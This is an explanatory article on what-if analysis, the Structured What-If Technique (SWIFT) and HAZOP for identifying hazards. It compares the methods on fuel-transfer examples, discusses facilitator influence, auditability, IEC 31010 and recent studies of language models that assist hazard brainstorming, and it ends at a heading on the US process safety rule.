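# What-If Analysis and the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) for Identifying Hazards

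## What-if analysis, SWIFT and HAZOP: what they are and where they came from

What-if analysis is a method for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. People who know the system, such as its designers and operators, ask one another questions like "what if this went wrong?" For each question, they write down the consequences, the existing safeguards and what still needs doing. The Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT) adds a facilitator, a prompt list of topics and checklists. Engineers usually present it as a quicker alternative to the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies the same short list of cue words to each part of a design in turn.

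HAZOP and SWIFT both come from the chemical industry. Hospitals and defence contractors have since adopted SWIFT, and reviewers have considered it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the products built on them. How much anyone should rely on a HAZOP or SWIFT study depends on how many of the hazards it finds. AI presents a further difficulty because nobody can yet divide these models into parts with known functions.

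### Hazards and how a team looks for them

*Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2022), a review of HAZOP, defines a hazard as a source of potential harm. With an electric kettle, for example, the boiling water is a hazard, and so is mains current in a wet kitchen. Hazard identification is the step of a risk assessment in which people list the hazards, before anyone estimates how likely or severe the harm would be.

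One could do this for the kettle by looking at it and thinking. One could also split it into base, heating element, cut-off switch, lid and cord and ask what might go wrong with each, or split the task of making tea into filling, boiling and pouring. Either split is a decomposition, which divides a system into parts, steps or functions that a team can examine one at a time. Going through the parts in order guards against forgetting one, such as the lid. But a toddler who reaches up to the worktop is neither a part of the kettle nor a step in making tea, so decomposition does not prompt the team to consider the toddler.

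A hazard missed at this stage is also missed in later steps, since nobody estimates the likelihood of a hazard that isn't on the list. In *HAZOP*, a paper from a process safety centre at Texas A&M University, Pasman and Rogers call the identification of accident scenarios an "Achilles heel" of risk assessment. They point out that many accidents followed a course nobody had thought of in the early analysis.

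### What SWIFT adds to a plain what-if analysis

Plain what-if analysis has almost no rules. The team members ask whatever questions occur to them, in any order, and answer from their own knowledge. This takes little effort, and a team can do it with no more than a sketch of the system. But the questions depend on who is on the team and what they happen to remember, so when the team runs out of questions, it cannot tell whether it has found all the hazards.

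SWIFT is an attempt to deal with that moment. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT* guidance describes it as a combination of checklists with brainstorming. The fullest account of the mechanics is DNV's *SWIFT for Hazard Identification* (2004), a course text from the Norwegian risk consultancy and ship classification company. Its prompt list has ten categories:

- material problems
- external effects or influences
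- operating errors and other human factors
- analytical or sampling errors
- equipment or instrumentation malfunction
- process upsets of unspecified origin
- utility failures
- integrity failure or loss of containment
- emergency operations
- environmental release

"Process upsets of unspecified origin" covers anything that doesn't fit another category. The team takes one category at a time and first asks its own questions, which may begin with "how could" or "is it possible" as well as "what if". When it runs out of questions, it turns to the checklist for that category, which contains more detailed ones. DNV warns that a team given the checklist at the start may treat it as a "cheat sheet" and stop thinking.

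A facilitator keeps the discussion moving and decides when a category is finished. Unlike a HAZOP leader, the facilitator may offer technical opinions, though DNV cautions against steering the result. A recorder fills in a log sheet with columns for category, question, consequences, safeguards and recommendation.

DNV says the team saves time by generally avoiding long discussion of areas where people already understand the hazards well, or where earlier analysis found none. That is sensible if the earlier analysis was right, but if it was wrong, the team will spend too little time on an area that needed more discussion.

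### One pipe, searched in two ways

A small example from DNV's course text shows how SWIFT and HAZOP differ. A site plans to have petrol delivered by road. A truck holding 30,000 litres will park beside a storage tank, and a pump will move the petrol through a pipe into the tank at 500 litres a minute, so a full load will take an hour.

Suppose a HAZOP team is reviewing the drawings of a finished design. It first divides the system into nodes, which are sections to review one by one. One node is the pipe from the truck to the tank. The team then states the node's design intent, which is to carry petrol from the truck to the tank at 500 litres a minute. Next it combines a parameter, such as "flow", with a guideword, such as "no". The result, "no flow", is a deviation from the design intent. The team works backwards to the deviation's causes and forwards to its consequences. A blockage, a failed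 pump or a burst pipe could stop the flow. Any of these would delay the delivery, and a burst pipe would also spill petrol onto the road. The team judges how bad each consequence could be without the protective devices already in the design, then considers those safeguards separately.

After considering "no flow", the team goes on to "less flow", "reverse flow" and the rest. The tables in Mocellin and colleagues' review contain eleven guidewords and twenty parameters, giving 220 possible pairs for a single node. Most are meaningless for a given pipe, such as "reverse viscosity", but the number of pairs shows why the method is slow. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that in the 1980s many teams applied every guideword to every parameter whether or not the result made sense. Later guidance addressed this by having teams draw up a matrix of the realistic pairs beforehand.

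A SWIFT team looking at the same pipe would turn to the category of operating errors, and somebody might ask, "What if the truck drives away while it is still connected?" DNV's log sheet includes this question and lists the consequences as damaged pipework, a possible leak and a fire. The only safeguard is the competence of the driver and the supplier, so the team recommends finding out whether the supplier's trucks have an interlock, a device that stops the truck from moving while the hose is attached.

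| Method | Prompt | What the team considers | Possible causes | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | "No" + flow | No petrol reaches the tank | Blockage, failed pump, burst pipe | Delivery stops; a burst pipe also spills petrol |
| HAZOP | "Less" + flow | Petrol arrives at under 500 litres a minute | Restriction or fouling in the pipe | Unloading takes more than an hour |
| HAZOP | "Reverse" + flow | Petrol runs back towards the truck | Defective one-way valve, incorrect operation | Spill at the truck |
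| SWIFT | Operating errors | The truck drives away while still connected | Already stated in the question | Damaged pipework, leak, fire |

A HAZOP team starts with one part of the system, here the pipe, and works through all the ways it can deviate from its purpose, whereas a SWIFT team starts with a type of problem, here human error, and looks for examples across the whole system. The two searches overlap a good deal. A HAZOP team might well identify the departing truck while listing causes of a burst pipe, and the guideword "other than" leads to the delivery of the wrong fuel, which DNV's log sheet lists under operating errors.

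They do not overlap completely. The last question in DNV's example concerns a fire at the storage tank that needs more water than the drains can hold, so contaminated water runs into the local river. No guideword applied to the flow in this pipe would lead a team to that scenario. HAZOP practitioners know about this problem, and the consultancy Primatech advises them to add "global nodes" for events such as flooding or a power cut, which affect many sections at once and which a team could miss while examining each section separately.

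SWIFT can also miss hazards that HAZOP would catch. None of the twelve questions on DNV's log sheet is about petrol flowing backwards or overfilling the tank. A HAZOP team would almost certainly consider both, because its fixed pairs include "reverse flow" and "more level" and are meant to raise problems even if nobody in the room is worried about them. The log sheet is a teaching example for a system at the sketch stage, so its omissions are weak evidence of what an experienced SWIFT team would find.

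Unlike SWIFT, HAZOP also requires that somebody be able to state what each node is for, because a deviation is a departure from the design intent. Mocellin and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a node.

In a third common method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each component of a system, or each step of a procedure, and asks how it could fail and how the failure would affect the rest of the system. For the petrol delivery, an FMEA would begin with the ways the pump could fail, whereas a HAZOP begins with the flow the pump is supposed to produce.

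### From a phenol plant to a trade mark

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). Rausand (2005), in lecture slides on the method, dates its basis to 1963 and traces it to "critical examination", a technique ICI managers already used to scrutinise their decisions. According to *Trevor Kletz*, Flavell-While's profile of the safety adviser who later made HAZOP famous, a production manager named Ken Gee decided to try critical examination on the design of a new phenol plant. *Safety first* (2016), an article in the Society of Chemical Industry's magazine *C&I*, reports that a team of three met three days a week for four months. The study found many hazards and operating problems that the company would not otherwise have foreseen. Kletz called it the first recognisable HAZOP but took no credit for it, because he had been too busy running existing plants to pay much attention to the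 new one.

In Crawley's different account, the phenol study took place in 1964 and was only a precursor, and the fully developed method was first tried in 1968, on a boiler plant, under Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell. Mocellin and colleagues put the origin in the 1970s. The ICI accounts differ mainly over what should count as the beginning, and the 1970s date fits the method's spread better than its invention.

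Crawley also explains what ICI wanted from HAZOP. The company was building much larger plants than before, and some of them did not work. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and a vinyl acetate plant closed for good within six months of starting up. The name includes "operability" because the method had to find reasons why a plant might fail to run, as well as why it might explode.

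HAZOP spread beyond ICI in 1974, when the Institution of Chemical Engineers first offered courses in it with ICI tutors. That June, an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, in the east of England, had killed 28 people, and the first course was full. A published guide followed in 1977, and Kletz's book in 1983. The international standard, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), was first published in 2001.

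SWIFT came later, and its history is less well documented. In a training handout, DNV calls SWIFT its trade mark and acknowledges a contribution from GE Plastics, then the plastics business of General Electric. Both claims warrant caution because DNV is describing its own product. The handout's worked example is dated June 1997, which suggests that DNV was teaching or using the technique by then. Others were working on similar methods. *The Structured What If/Checklist*, a DuPont conference presentation by Clements, called that company's version a new twist on an old approach.

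DNV and the Ministry of Defence both describe SWIFT as an efficient alternative to HAZOP, but they give different reasons for choosing it. DNV recommends it where one can demonstrate that the circumstances "do not warrant the rigor of a HAZOP", so the choice depends on how much effort the risk deserves. The Ministry recommends it where HAZOP is "not appropriate" for the system. That reason would apply even to a very dangerous system if it had no pipes and vessels to examine. In *Beyond FMEA*, Card, Ward and Clarkson (2012) introduced SWIFT to healthcare managers as a more efficient alternative to FMEA.

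### Thorough, nearly complete, complete

Writers on these methods claim that a study was thorough, that it found most of the hazards, or that it found all of them. These three claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

A study is thorough if the right people attended, had up-to-date drawings and worked through every category or guideword. An outsider can check much of this from the records. The check is easier for a HAZOP, because the list of pairs exists in advance and any gap is visible. A SWIFT log sheet shows which categories the team opened, but not which questions the team never thought of. Even a HAZOP record may be incomplete. Mocellin and colleagues note that some teams write down only the deviations that led to a risk, so a reader cannot tell whether the team dismissed the other deviations or skipped them.

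To claim that a study found most of the hazards is to claim high coverage, meaning that most of the relevant hazards ended up on its list. Evaluators can't get the total number of hazards from the study itself, so they need another source, such as later accidents or a second team's list. One finding can make a study plainly worthwhile without showing what share of the hazards it caught, as with a 1984 HAZOP for the Clyde oil platform that Crawley describes. The study found that a surge of gas could blow out the liquid seal in a degasser, the vessel that separates gas from returning drilling mud, and the platform got a deeper seal. Deepwater Horizon, the rig lost in the 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, had an off-the-shelf degasser, and its seal blew.

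Regulators sometimes ask operators to show that a study found every hazard, which is the hardest claim to support. Wilde Analysis, a British consultancy, ran SWIFT workshops for a BAE Systems test facility at Barrow-in-Furness. It reports that the rules on major accident hazards required the operator to demonstrate that it had identified "all hazards and hazardous scenarios". Log sheets from a workshop can show that a competent team discussed every system on the site, but not that the team found every hazard.

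DNV's course text says that the question categories help to ensure "complete coverage of all the various types of failures". A team can cover every type and still miss a particular failure within one of them, but DNV's wording makes the two kinds of coverage easy to confuse. Mocellin and colleagues make a similar complaint about HAZOP. They write that its formal structure gives practitioners a "false sense" that the analysis is comprehensive, and they expect the risk of omissions to grow with the number of items and the complexity of the system.

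Crawley, who has spent much of his career promoting HAZOP, describes an accident on an offshore platform where two water tanks shared a vent and one of them collapsed. The investigators rejected every explanation they tried, then ran a HAZOP on the drawings. At one guideword a team member realised, haltingly, that the slope of the vent line would let water collect at the end. The water had sealed the vent, so no air could get in and the tank caved in as it emptied. Crawley thinks a HAZOP held before the accident would "probably not" have found the fault, even though the slope was already on the drawings.

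## A ship-to-ship fuel transfer: a SWIFT study from preparation to log sheet

The slope of that vent line was on the drawings, but whether a team asks about such a thing depends on who is in the room, what they have read beforehand and how the facilitator runs the meeting. The UK Ministry of Defence gives instructions for each step of a SWIFT study and a short worked example, in which a tanker pumps fuel through a hose to another ship. The tanker carries up to 50 cubic metres and the other ship's tank holds 20. At 500 litres a minute, the pump would fill that tank from empty in 40 minutes. A full tanker carries two and a half times what the tank can hold, so somebody has to stop the pump before the tank overflows.

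### Before the meeting

The Ministry recommends a team of four to eight, including the facilitator and the recorder. At least one member should have engineering knowledge of the vessel, and one or two should have operated it, for instance as captain or navigation officer. Maintenance staff, instrument specialists and others join if the system requires their expertise. A study of the fuel transfer would presumably need people from both ships, since a mistake on one can spill fuel on the other.

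The team needs the same documents as for a HAZOP, so any time SWIFT saves has to come from the meeting itself. The facilitator also has to compile the checklist, and the Ministry suggests drawing on legislation, accident reports, standards, older checklists and task analysis (a step-by-step description of what the operators do). Experts who can't attend may send questions for the facilitator to add.

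Once the team has assembled, the facilitator explains the method and the system. If the study concerns a change to an existing system, the team discusses the reason for the change, its likely effect on safety, and how long it will last. The team then agrees on the boundaries of the study and the kinds of harm it will consider. A team that sets the boundary at the tank, for example, may never discuss water in the fuel, which does little harm during the transfer but could stop the ship's engines the next day.

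Turner (2019), in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process*, treated the hazard workshop as a system and listed the ways it can fail. One is that part of the design goes ahead unexamined because it falls outside the study or between two of its sections. Turner recommends reviewing each boundary twice, once from each side. For the fuel transfer, the team would start with the tanker and ask what a fault there could do to the receiving ship, and what the receiving ship could do to the tanker. It would ask both questions again when it studied the receiving ship. For example, somebody on the receiving ship might shut a valve while the tanker's pump is still running, and a team that studied each ship alone could easily miss that combination.

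The sections of a SWIFT study are usually larger than HAZOP nodes. The Ministry's examples are a ship's whole propulsion system and everything the crew does between the berth and the harbour mouth. It advises smaller sections where the materials are unusually hazardous, the controls are very complex or an accident could kill several people. For these sections the facilitator may switch to HAZOP, which the Ministry calls "more systematic and rigorous" and better at finding failures that aren't obvious. It also says that SWIFT suits systems with fairly simple failure scenarios, and that people most often use it to supplement more structured techniques.

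The example treats the fuel transfer as one section. Its log sheet has a field for the design intention, which is to move fuel from the tanker's storage to the ship's tank. So a SWIFT team may well write down what a system is for, but unlike a HAZOP team, it doesn't have to derive its questions from that statement.

### Ten kinds of question

The facilitator begins by collecting what the team already knows about the activity's hazards, previous incidents, the existing controls and what would happen if those controls failed. The facilitator then introduces the first category on the prompt list.

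The Ministry names the ten categories of the original process-industry list without defining them. The meanings in this table are interpretations, based on the Ministry's sample checklists where those help. Most of the questions are invented for the fuel transfer.

| Category | What it covers | A question about the fuel transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Material problems | Dangerous or unexpected properties of the substances | What if there is water in the fuel? |
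| External effects or influences | Weather, neighbouring activities, sabotage | What if the sea gets rough halfway through? |
| Operating errors and other human factors | Slips and rule-breaking, and also staffing, workload and training | What if the operator connects the hose to the wrong tank? |
| Analytical or sampling errors | Wrong test results, or samples that don't represent the whole | What if the sample is clean but the load isn't? |
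| Equipment or instrumentation malfunction | Machines that fail and gauges that mislead | What if the tank's level gauge sticks? |
| Process upsets of unspecified origin | Abnormal conditions whose cause nobody has yet identified | What if the pressure in the hose suddenly rises? |
| Utility failures | Loss of power, air, water or communications | What if the two crews lose radio contact? |
| Integrity failure or loss of containment | Leaks and breaks in whatever holds the substance | What if the hose ruptures? |
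| Emergency operations | Whether people can respond in time, and what the response itself could damage | What if one ship has to move away at once? |
| Environmental release | Where an escaped substance goes and what it harms | What if spilled fuel reaches the sea? |

"Process upsets of unspecified origin" is the most unusual of the ten headings because it names a disturbance and leaves the cause open. Most of the others suggest a cause, such as a person, a gauge or the weather. Starting with the disturbance lets the team consider a rise in pressure that nobody would have thought to attribute to a valve or an operator. This is the closest SWIFT comes to HAZOP, where the guideword "more" would produce the same sort of deviation.

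Process-industry teams take the categories in the order above. In other industries, the facilitator has the team rank them by the system's hazards and starts with the highest-ranked. The Ministry's own list for ships has nine categories. It adds maintenance but has no heading for material problems or process upsets, so a team using it would need another prompt to think of water in the fuel.

Other prompt lists differ more. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes SWIFT as using guidewords such as "timing" and "amount", which are close to HAZOP's. Ricketts, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating an incident dataset with a question and answering language model*, ran a SWIFT study of a surveillance drone under eight headings, including fire, mid-air collision and ground handling. Most of these are kinds of accident rather than causes, so the team worked backwards from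 the accident. SWIFT teams can therefore search for hazards in quite different ways, and a reader needs to see a study's prompt list before judging it.

### Questions first, answers later

Within a category, the team poses as many questions as it can, and the recorder writes them down before anyone tries to answer them. The Ministry reasons that an interruption can make people forget a question they were about to ask, or stop them from ever thinking of it. In the fuel transfer, "What if the hose ruptures?" could easily lead to twenty minutes of discussion about hose testing, and by then someone with a question about the pump may have forgotten it.

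The facilitator brings out the checklist only when the team has run out of its own questions, so that nobody relies on it instead of thinking for themselves. It lists reminders such as fog, shift patterns and scaffolding.

The Ministry is inconsistent about whether the team should see the checklist. In one place it tells the facilitator to circulate the list to all team members for review before the first session, and in another it says that the experts who brainstorm should not receive checklists at all. Having members suggest additions beforehand and then keeping the list out of sight during the meeting would not resolve the conflict, because the list is withheld to find out what they would think of without having read it.

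When the team runs out of questions, the recorder reads them back one at a time. For each one, the team works out how the system would respond and what harm could follow, then decides whether the existing safeguards are good enough. If they aren't, it makes a recommendation before moving on.

In the example, one question under operating errors is what happens if the operator connects the hose to the wrong tank on the receiving ship. That tank might already be nearly full, and the fuel could overflow. The only safeguard on the log sheet is the operator's training and competence, which is weak because the scenario already involves a trained operator making a mistake. The team recommends an independent check that the right tank is lined up before pumping starts.

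The team also asks what would happen if the hose ruptured. Fuel would spray onto one of the ships, risking fire and pollution. The safeguards here are better. The crew inspects the hose before each use and tests it every six months, and an operator can stop the pump and close the valves by hand. But at 500 litres a minute, about 1,000 litres could escape if the operator needs two minutes to reach the controls. The team recommends powered valves on both ships so that someone can cut off the fuel quickly.

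The third question is about the pump casing, which could fail in cold weather and spill fuel on the tanker. The only safeguard is an annual inspection. The team recommends checking whether the pump is made of cast iron, which has been known to crack in the cold, and replacing it if so. This is the most specialised question on the log sheet. A prompt such as "integrity failure" might lead anyone to ask about a leaking pump, but somebody had to know how cast iron behaves in the cold. The Ministry's sample checklist lists "cold" under external factors, so a team that looked only under integrity failures would miss it.

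Another question on the log sheet concerns an emergency in which either ship has to manoeuvre while the hose is still attached. The crews would normally disconnect first, so the team recommends examining whether they can do so quickly enough. The team makes no recommendation about heavy seas. The crews already stop transferring fuel above wind force 4 and keep the ships 50 metres apart, which the team evidently considered sufficient.

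The Ministry wants recommendations to state the problem and the objective, and to leave designers free to choose a solution. The example only partly follows this advice. The entry on emergencies recommends a review of the hose connections, which leaves the choice of solution open. The entry on ruptures specifies powered valves, although a remote stop for the pump might achieve much of the same effect.

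After the last category, the facilitator asks whether the team has "anything else" to raise. For a team using the nine ship categories, this may be the only chance to mention water in the fuel without forcing it under an unsuitable heading. The team then ranks its recommendations for management, who must track them to completion as they would after a HAZOP.

### The same transfer with HAZOP guidewords

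Suppose a HAZOP team studied the same system and treated the pump, hose and receiving tank as one node. The design intent would be to move fuel into the ship's tank at 500 litres a minute until the tank is full enough. The comparison in the table is an illustration, not a record of a real HAZOP.

| HAZOP pair | What the team would probably raise first | Whether the SWIFT log sheet includes it |
|---|---|---|
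| "No" + flow | The pump fails, or somebody leaves a valve shut | No |
| "More" + level | The pump keeps running after the tank is full | Only as a result of connecting the wrong tank |
| "Reverse" + flow | Fuel siphons back to the tanker when the pump stops | No |
| "Less" + temperature | Cold weather damages the pump or the hose | Yes, as the cracked pump casing |
| "Other than" + composition | The tanker delivers the wrong fuel | No |

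For the overfilled tank, a HAZOP team that paired "more" with "level" would see that the tanker can hold 30 cubic metres more than the ship's tank, and would ask what stops the pump. The SWIFT team in the example considers overflow only as a result of connecting the wrong tank, so it recommends a check on the connection. That check would not prevent an overflow if an operator connected the right tank, was called away and came back after an hour.

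Other hazards, such as heavy seas and an emergency manoeuvre, come up sooner in SWIFT, because sailors readily think of them and each fits one of the categories. In the HAZOP, the team would have to identify both as possible causes of a broken hose, under "no flow" or a pair to do with leaks. A team that included a ship's captain would probably do so, but a team of pump engineers might list wear and overpressure as the causes and move on to the next pair.

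Neither method supplies the knowledge about cast iron. HAZOP has the advantage that "less temperature" would make the team discuss the cold, but the team could still conclude that the pump would be fine.

The example has only five questions, and in a full session "What if the level gauge sticks?" would lead straight to the overfilled tank. So the table shows the order in which the two methods tend to reach hazards, not which method would find more overall.

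HAZOP's orderly method makes it repetitive. Turner (2018), in *Improving Analysis of Hazard & Risk Identification Workshops*, recorded the start time of every line in a two-day HAZOP of an unmanned North Sea platform. The team produced 201 lines at an average of 17.3 an hour. About half (104) were new, fully developed hazards. Another 26 partly copied earlier lines, 45 only referred back to an earlier line, and 26 recorded that there was no hazard. So roughly a third of the lines repeated something, which supports the Ministry's claim that SWIFT is quick because it avoids going over the same deviations. The time saved would be less than a third, though, if writing "see above" takes only a moment. The 26 lines with no hazard are still useful to a later reader.

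### What a facilitator can do to a study

The Ministry lets a SWIFT facilitator join the technical discussion because the facilitator may have written the checklist and may know the system better than anyone else in the room. It would be odd for that person to withhold a relevant question. But a facilitator can also steer the outcome in many ways without meaning to.

The facilitator may offer the first question in a category, and the team is likely to follow that lead. A facilitator who used to maintain pumps might start with the pump. The facilitator also keeps the checklist, judges when the team has run out of ideas and decides which topics are relevant. If the facilitator thinks radio contact is irrelevant, the log sheet may contain nothing about it.

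The facilitator also influences the study by choosing the order in which the team answers the questions. The Ministry allows the facilitator to save time by starting with the questions that have the worst consequences, because one broad recommendation may deal with several other questions. In the fuel transfer, the powered valves recommended for a ruptured hose would also limit a spill from a cracked pump. A tired team could decide that this settles the question about the pump and never ask what the pump is made of. The Ministry recognizes this risk and insists that the team still consider every question.

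For a narrow study, the facilitator may also act as recorder. The Ministry advises against this if the meeting will last more than half a day, because someone doing both jobs under time pressure will leave things out of the minutes. But in the two-day HAZOP that Turner timed, one person ran the discussion and kept the record for a group of fourteen.

Turner's 2019 analysis of how workshops fail includes several failures that a facilitator should catch. A hazard the team identifies may never get into the record. The scribe may mishear or be unable to keep up. Sessions may run so long that people stop concentrating. A later reviewer of the report may change the team's conclusions without asking them. This was a desk study, and it gives no figures for how often these failures happen, but Turner points out that a workshop repeats some steps hundreds of times, so even a small chance of error matters.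 If the scribe had a 1% chance of losing each hazard, independently of the others, the expected loss over 200 hazards would be two, and the chance of losing at least one would be about 87%.

### Language models as contributors of questions

According to the Ministry, SWIFT "relies exclusively on the knowledge of the participants". A language model could add to that knowledge, but it raises the same problem as a checklist, because the team has to decide when to look at the model's output.

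Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, left out the team. They gave four models the same piping drawing and instructions, had each one fill in HAZOP worksheets, and compared the results with a worksheet by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The worksheets also listed far more procedures than other kinds of safeguard. The models included GPT-4o, which newer models have long since overtaken, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would do. The gap between similarity and validity is still a reason not to judge such a worksheet by how professional it looks.

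Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, used the model in a more structured workflow. In a small manufacturing case, this workflow produced a better list of hazards than an off-the-shelf model did, and it took less of the experts' time than a workshop. The list was still less complete than the one the experts produced without the workflow.

In the drone study by Ricketts and colleagues, people asked the questions and the models retrieved answers from a collection of British military incident reports. When somebody asked how rodents could damage the ground control station, one model returned reports of animals chewing pipes and fibre-optic cables, and of a rat that had got inside. It also returned an unrelated sentence about something, possibly a vehicle, hitting a concrete pillar. The researchers judged both of their models useful in the SWIFT activity, though they didn't count how many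 hazards the models added. This use fits the method well, since the Ministry already wants previous incidents considered, but it depends on somebody thinking to ask about a hazard such as rodents.

Two experiments from 2026 tested what happens when a team brainstorms with a model's help. Both covered the risks of AI products and neither used SWIFT or HAZOP, but the set-up was similar, with a handful of people in a room, a structured method and limited time.

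Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, ran ten workshops with 54 people, in which only some teams had a language model available. In the six workshops on a chatbot companion, the teams with the model produced 48% more "impacts", a category that combines benefits, risks and ways of reducing the risks. They listed 96 risks, 20% more than the 80 from teams without the model. In the other four workshops, on a system for allocating donor kidneys, teams with the model listed 46 risks and those without it 42. Each side had only three teams for the chatbot and two for the kidneys, so a single talkative team could account for much of the difference, and a longer list does not prove higher coverage.

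The participants' comments on timing are more useful to a SWIFT facilitator. An early version of the tool offered unrequested ideas every few minutes, and participants found this intrusive. They preferred to ask for hints once they had run out of their own ideas, which is how the Ministry wants teams to use the checklist. They also liked using the model when time was running out, but one participant noticed that the team was then "less critical of what the tool said". A SWIFT team that turns to the checklist when time is short may well be less critical of it too.

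Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, did the opposite and gave teams a list before they started. Eleven teams, with 40 people in total, looked for the risks of a chatbot companion. Five teams first read risks that AI practitioners had thought of. The other six read the same number of risks from a network of language-model agents, each playing a different role, such as a parent or a policy maker. The teams that read the agents' list then found about 21 risks each, compared with about 16 for the teams that read the practitioners' list.

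Every team in the experiment got a list, so the experiment compared lists but did not test whether to hold the checklist back. The same researchers also compared the output of their model set-ups with 244 risks that the practitioners had come up with unaided. Only 108, or 44%, matched anything from the models. A team that took the models' lists as complete would have missed more than half of what people had found on their own.

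Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues on theoretical grounds that people should finish their own analysis before asking a model for gaps. Engineers who start from a model's analysis tend to spend their effort checking it, because checking is a bounded task with visible progress, whereas looking for what is missing could go on indefinitely. Siddique estimates, but has not measured, that checking takes 60% to 70% of their effort. Even when people do their own analysis first, they may lose confidence in a hazard that the model doesn't mention, and drop it.

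The argument seems plausible, and it would apply equally to a paper checklist. Neither of the 2026 experiments tested it, which would require giving the same list to some teams at the start and to others at the end.

### What an auditor can check

The Ministry acknowledges that a SWIFT study can only be as complete as the preparation of its checklist allows, and that its value depends on the facilitator's experience and the team's knowledge. The results are also mostly descriptive, so a manager who wants to know whether a ruptured hose is more likely than a cracked pump will need to add something like a risk matrix, which rates each hazard by likelihood and severity.

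For anyone who has to rely on a study without having been there, the most serious weakness is that there is "no formal structure against which to audit". An auditor who saw nothing under utility failures on the fuel-transfer log sheet could at least ask whether the team discussed them. Under operating errors, the auditor would find one question, about the wrong tank, but couldn't tell whether one was enough, because there is no expected number. Nothing on the sheet would suggest checking for an operator who leaves the pump running. With a HAZOP record, the auditor could look for "more level" and object if it wasn't there.

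The auditor could compare the log sheet with the checklist, if the facilitator kept it. This would catch an item that the team skipped, but anything the facilitator never thought of will be missing from both, because the same facilitator wrote the checklist. Accident reports from other ships would be more independent, but they wouldn't help with accidents that haven't happened yet, or with a question that somebody asked and the recorder failed to write down. A team could make the auditor's job easier by keeping its raw list of questions, including the ones it quickly dismissed. This would take almost no extra work, since the recorder has to write those questions down before anyone answers them.

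## IEC 31010 and the US process safety rule: where a what-if study is accepted

Standards bodies and regulators accept what-if studies even though an auditor has little to check them against. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) describes SWIFT in IEC 31010, a guide to risk assessment techniques whose second edition dates from 2019. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) lets companies that handle dangerous chemicals use a what-if study to meet a legal duty. Neither organisation sets a minimum for how much a study must cover.

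### SWIFT and HAZOP in IEC 31010

Malaysia has adopted the IEC guide as a national standard, *MS IEC 31010:2021* (Standards Malaysia, 2021). The guide covers about forty techniques, from brainstorming to game theory.

IEC 31010 presents SWIFT as a high-level method that a team can use on its own, often to examine a change to a plant, a procedure or an organisation. A team can also use SWIFT first, to find out which parts of a system are worth the expense of a HAZOP or an FMEA. On a large site this could save a great deal of work, as long as the team is right about which parts don't need the more detailed study.

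The study requires a clear understanding of the system and a team drawn from several functions. The facilitator studies the plans and drawings, interviews people and usually splits the system into elements. IEC considers it a strength that the rest of the team needs little preparation. The study produces a risk register with a ranked list of actions.

IEC's version of SWIFT, which uses guidewords such as "timing" and "amount", is closer to HAZOP than DNV's. IEC calls SWIFT "a simpler form of HAZOP" in a summary table, though it also notes that SWIFT teams examine larger sections and don't work from the design intent.

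IEC also lists SWIFT's speed and the wide range of things it can examine as strengths. The team looks at how the whole system responds to a problem, which it might not do if it examined component failures one at a time. The people who run the existing safeguards take part, which reminds them that they are responsible for them.

IEC names three limitations. A study may miss hazards if the team has too little experience or the prompt list has gaps. A high-level discussion may not reveal complex, detailed or correlated causes. The recommendations also tend to be generic, so designing a robust safeguard requires further analysis. In the fuel transfer, for example, the team recommended powered valves but didn't work out how fast they should close or what would happen to the pressure in the hose if they closed while the pump was running.

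HAZOP has different weaknesses. It is expensive and repetitive, and IEC warns that the discussion can focus on design details and neglect wider or external issues. IEC also warns that the draft design and its intent limit what the team considers. Designers on the team may find it hard to look for problems in their own work. A HAZOP therefore may not find everything a SWIFT study would have found.

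An annex rates each technique. The ratings for SWIFT and HAZOP include these:

| Characteristic | SWIFT | HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed at the start | Medium | Medium |
| Expertise | Low to moderate | High for the facilitator, moderate for participants |
| Time and cost | Low to medium | Medium to high |
| Identifying risks | Strongly applicable | Strongly applicable |
| Analysing consequences | Strongly applicable | Applicable |
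| Analysing likelihood | Applicable | Not applicable |
| Evaluating whether a risk matters | Applicable | Not applicable |

The equal ratings for information fit the Ministry of Defence's advice that a SWIFT team needs the same documents as a HAZOP team. For expertise, "low" means people can use the method intuitively or after a day or two of training, and "high" means they need significant training or specialist knowledge.

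IEC 31010 rates time and cost but doesn't give hours. The North Sea platform HAZOP that Turner timed gives some idea of the upper end. Fourteen people spent about 11.6 hours in discussion, or roughly 160 person-hours, excluding preparation and follow-up. One would need a SWIFT study of the same platform to know how much of this time SWIFT would save.

SWIFT has better ratings than HAZOP in the last four rows of the table, probably because IEC's description of SWIFT includes a step in which the team ranks its actions by level of risk, and its description of HAZOP doesn't. This doesn't mean SWIFT finds more hazards, because the ratings only cover what people can use a technique for.

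IEC classes SWIFT as a structured form of brainstorming, so what it writes about brainstorming is useful for judging coverage. It reports that groups generate fewer ideas than the same people working alone. In a group, ideas converge, some get lost while people wait to speak, and people make less mental effort. One remedy is the nominal group technique, in which everybody writes down ideas in silence before the group discusses them. A SWIFT team could easily do this at the start of each category, though the SWIFT entry doesn't suggest it. The Ministry's procedure, in which the team calls out questions for a recorder, is open to all three problems.

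IEC also concedes that it is difficult to show that a brainstorming session was comprehensive. It thinks a structured technique is likely to be more comprehensive than an unstructured workshop, and easier to use as proof of due diligence. Due diligence means that an organisation took reasonable care, which does not prove that it identified every hazard.

IEC 31010 is guidance. IEC doesn't certify studies, and it makes no recommendation about the "efficacy of any given technique in any given circumstance", so a company that writes "in accordance with IEC 31010" on a SWIFT report tells the reader only which description of the method it followed. IEC also wants the people who present a study to state how confident they are that the results are complete. The log sheets from DNV and the Ministry have no column for this, but a team could add a sentence about it to its report.

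### What the US rule asks of every study
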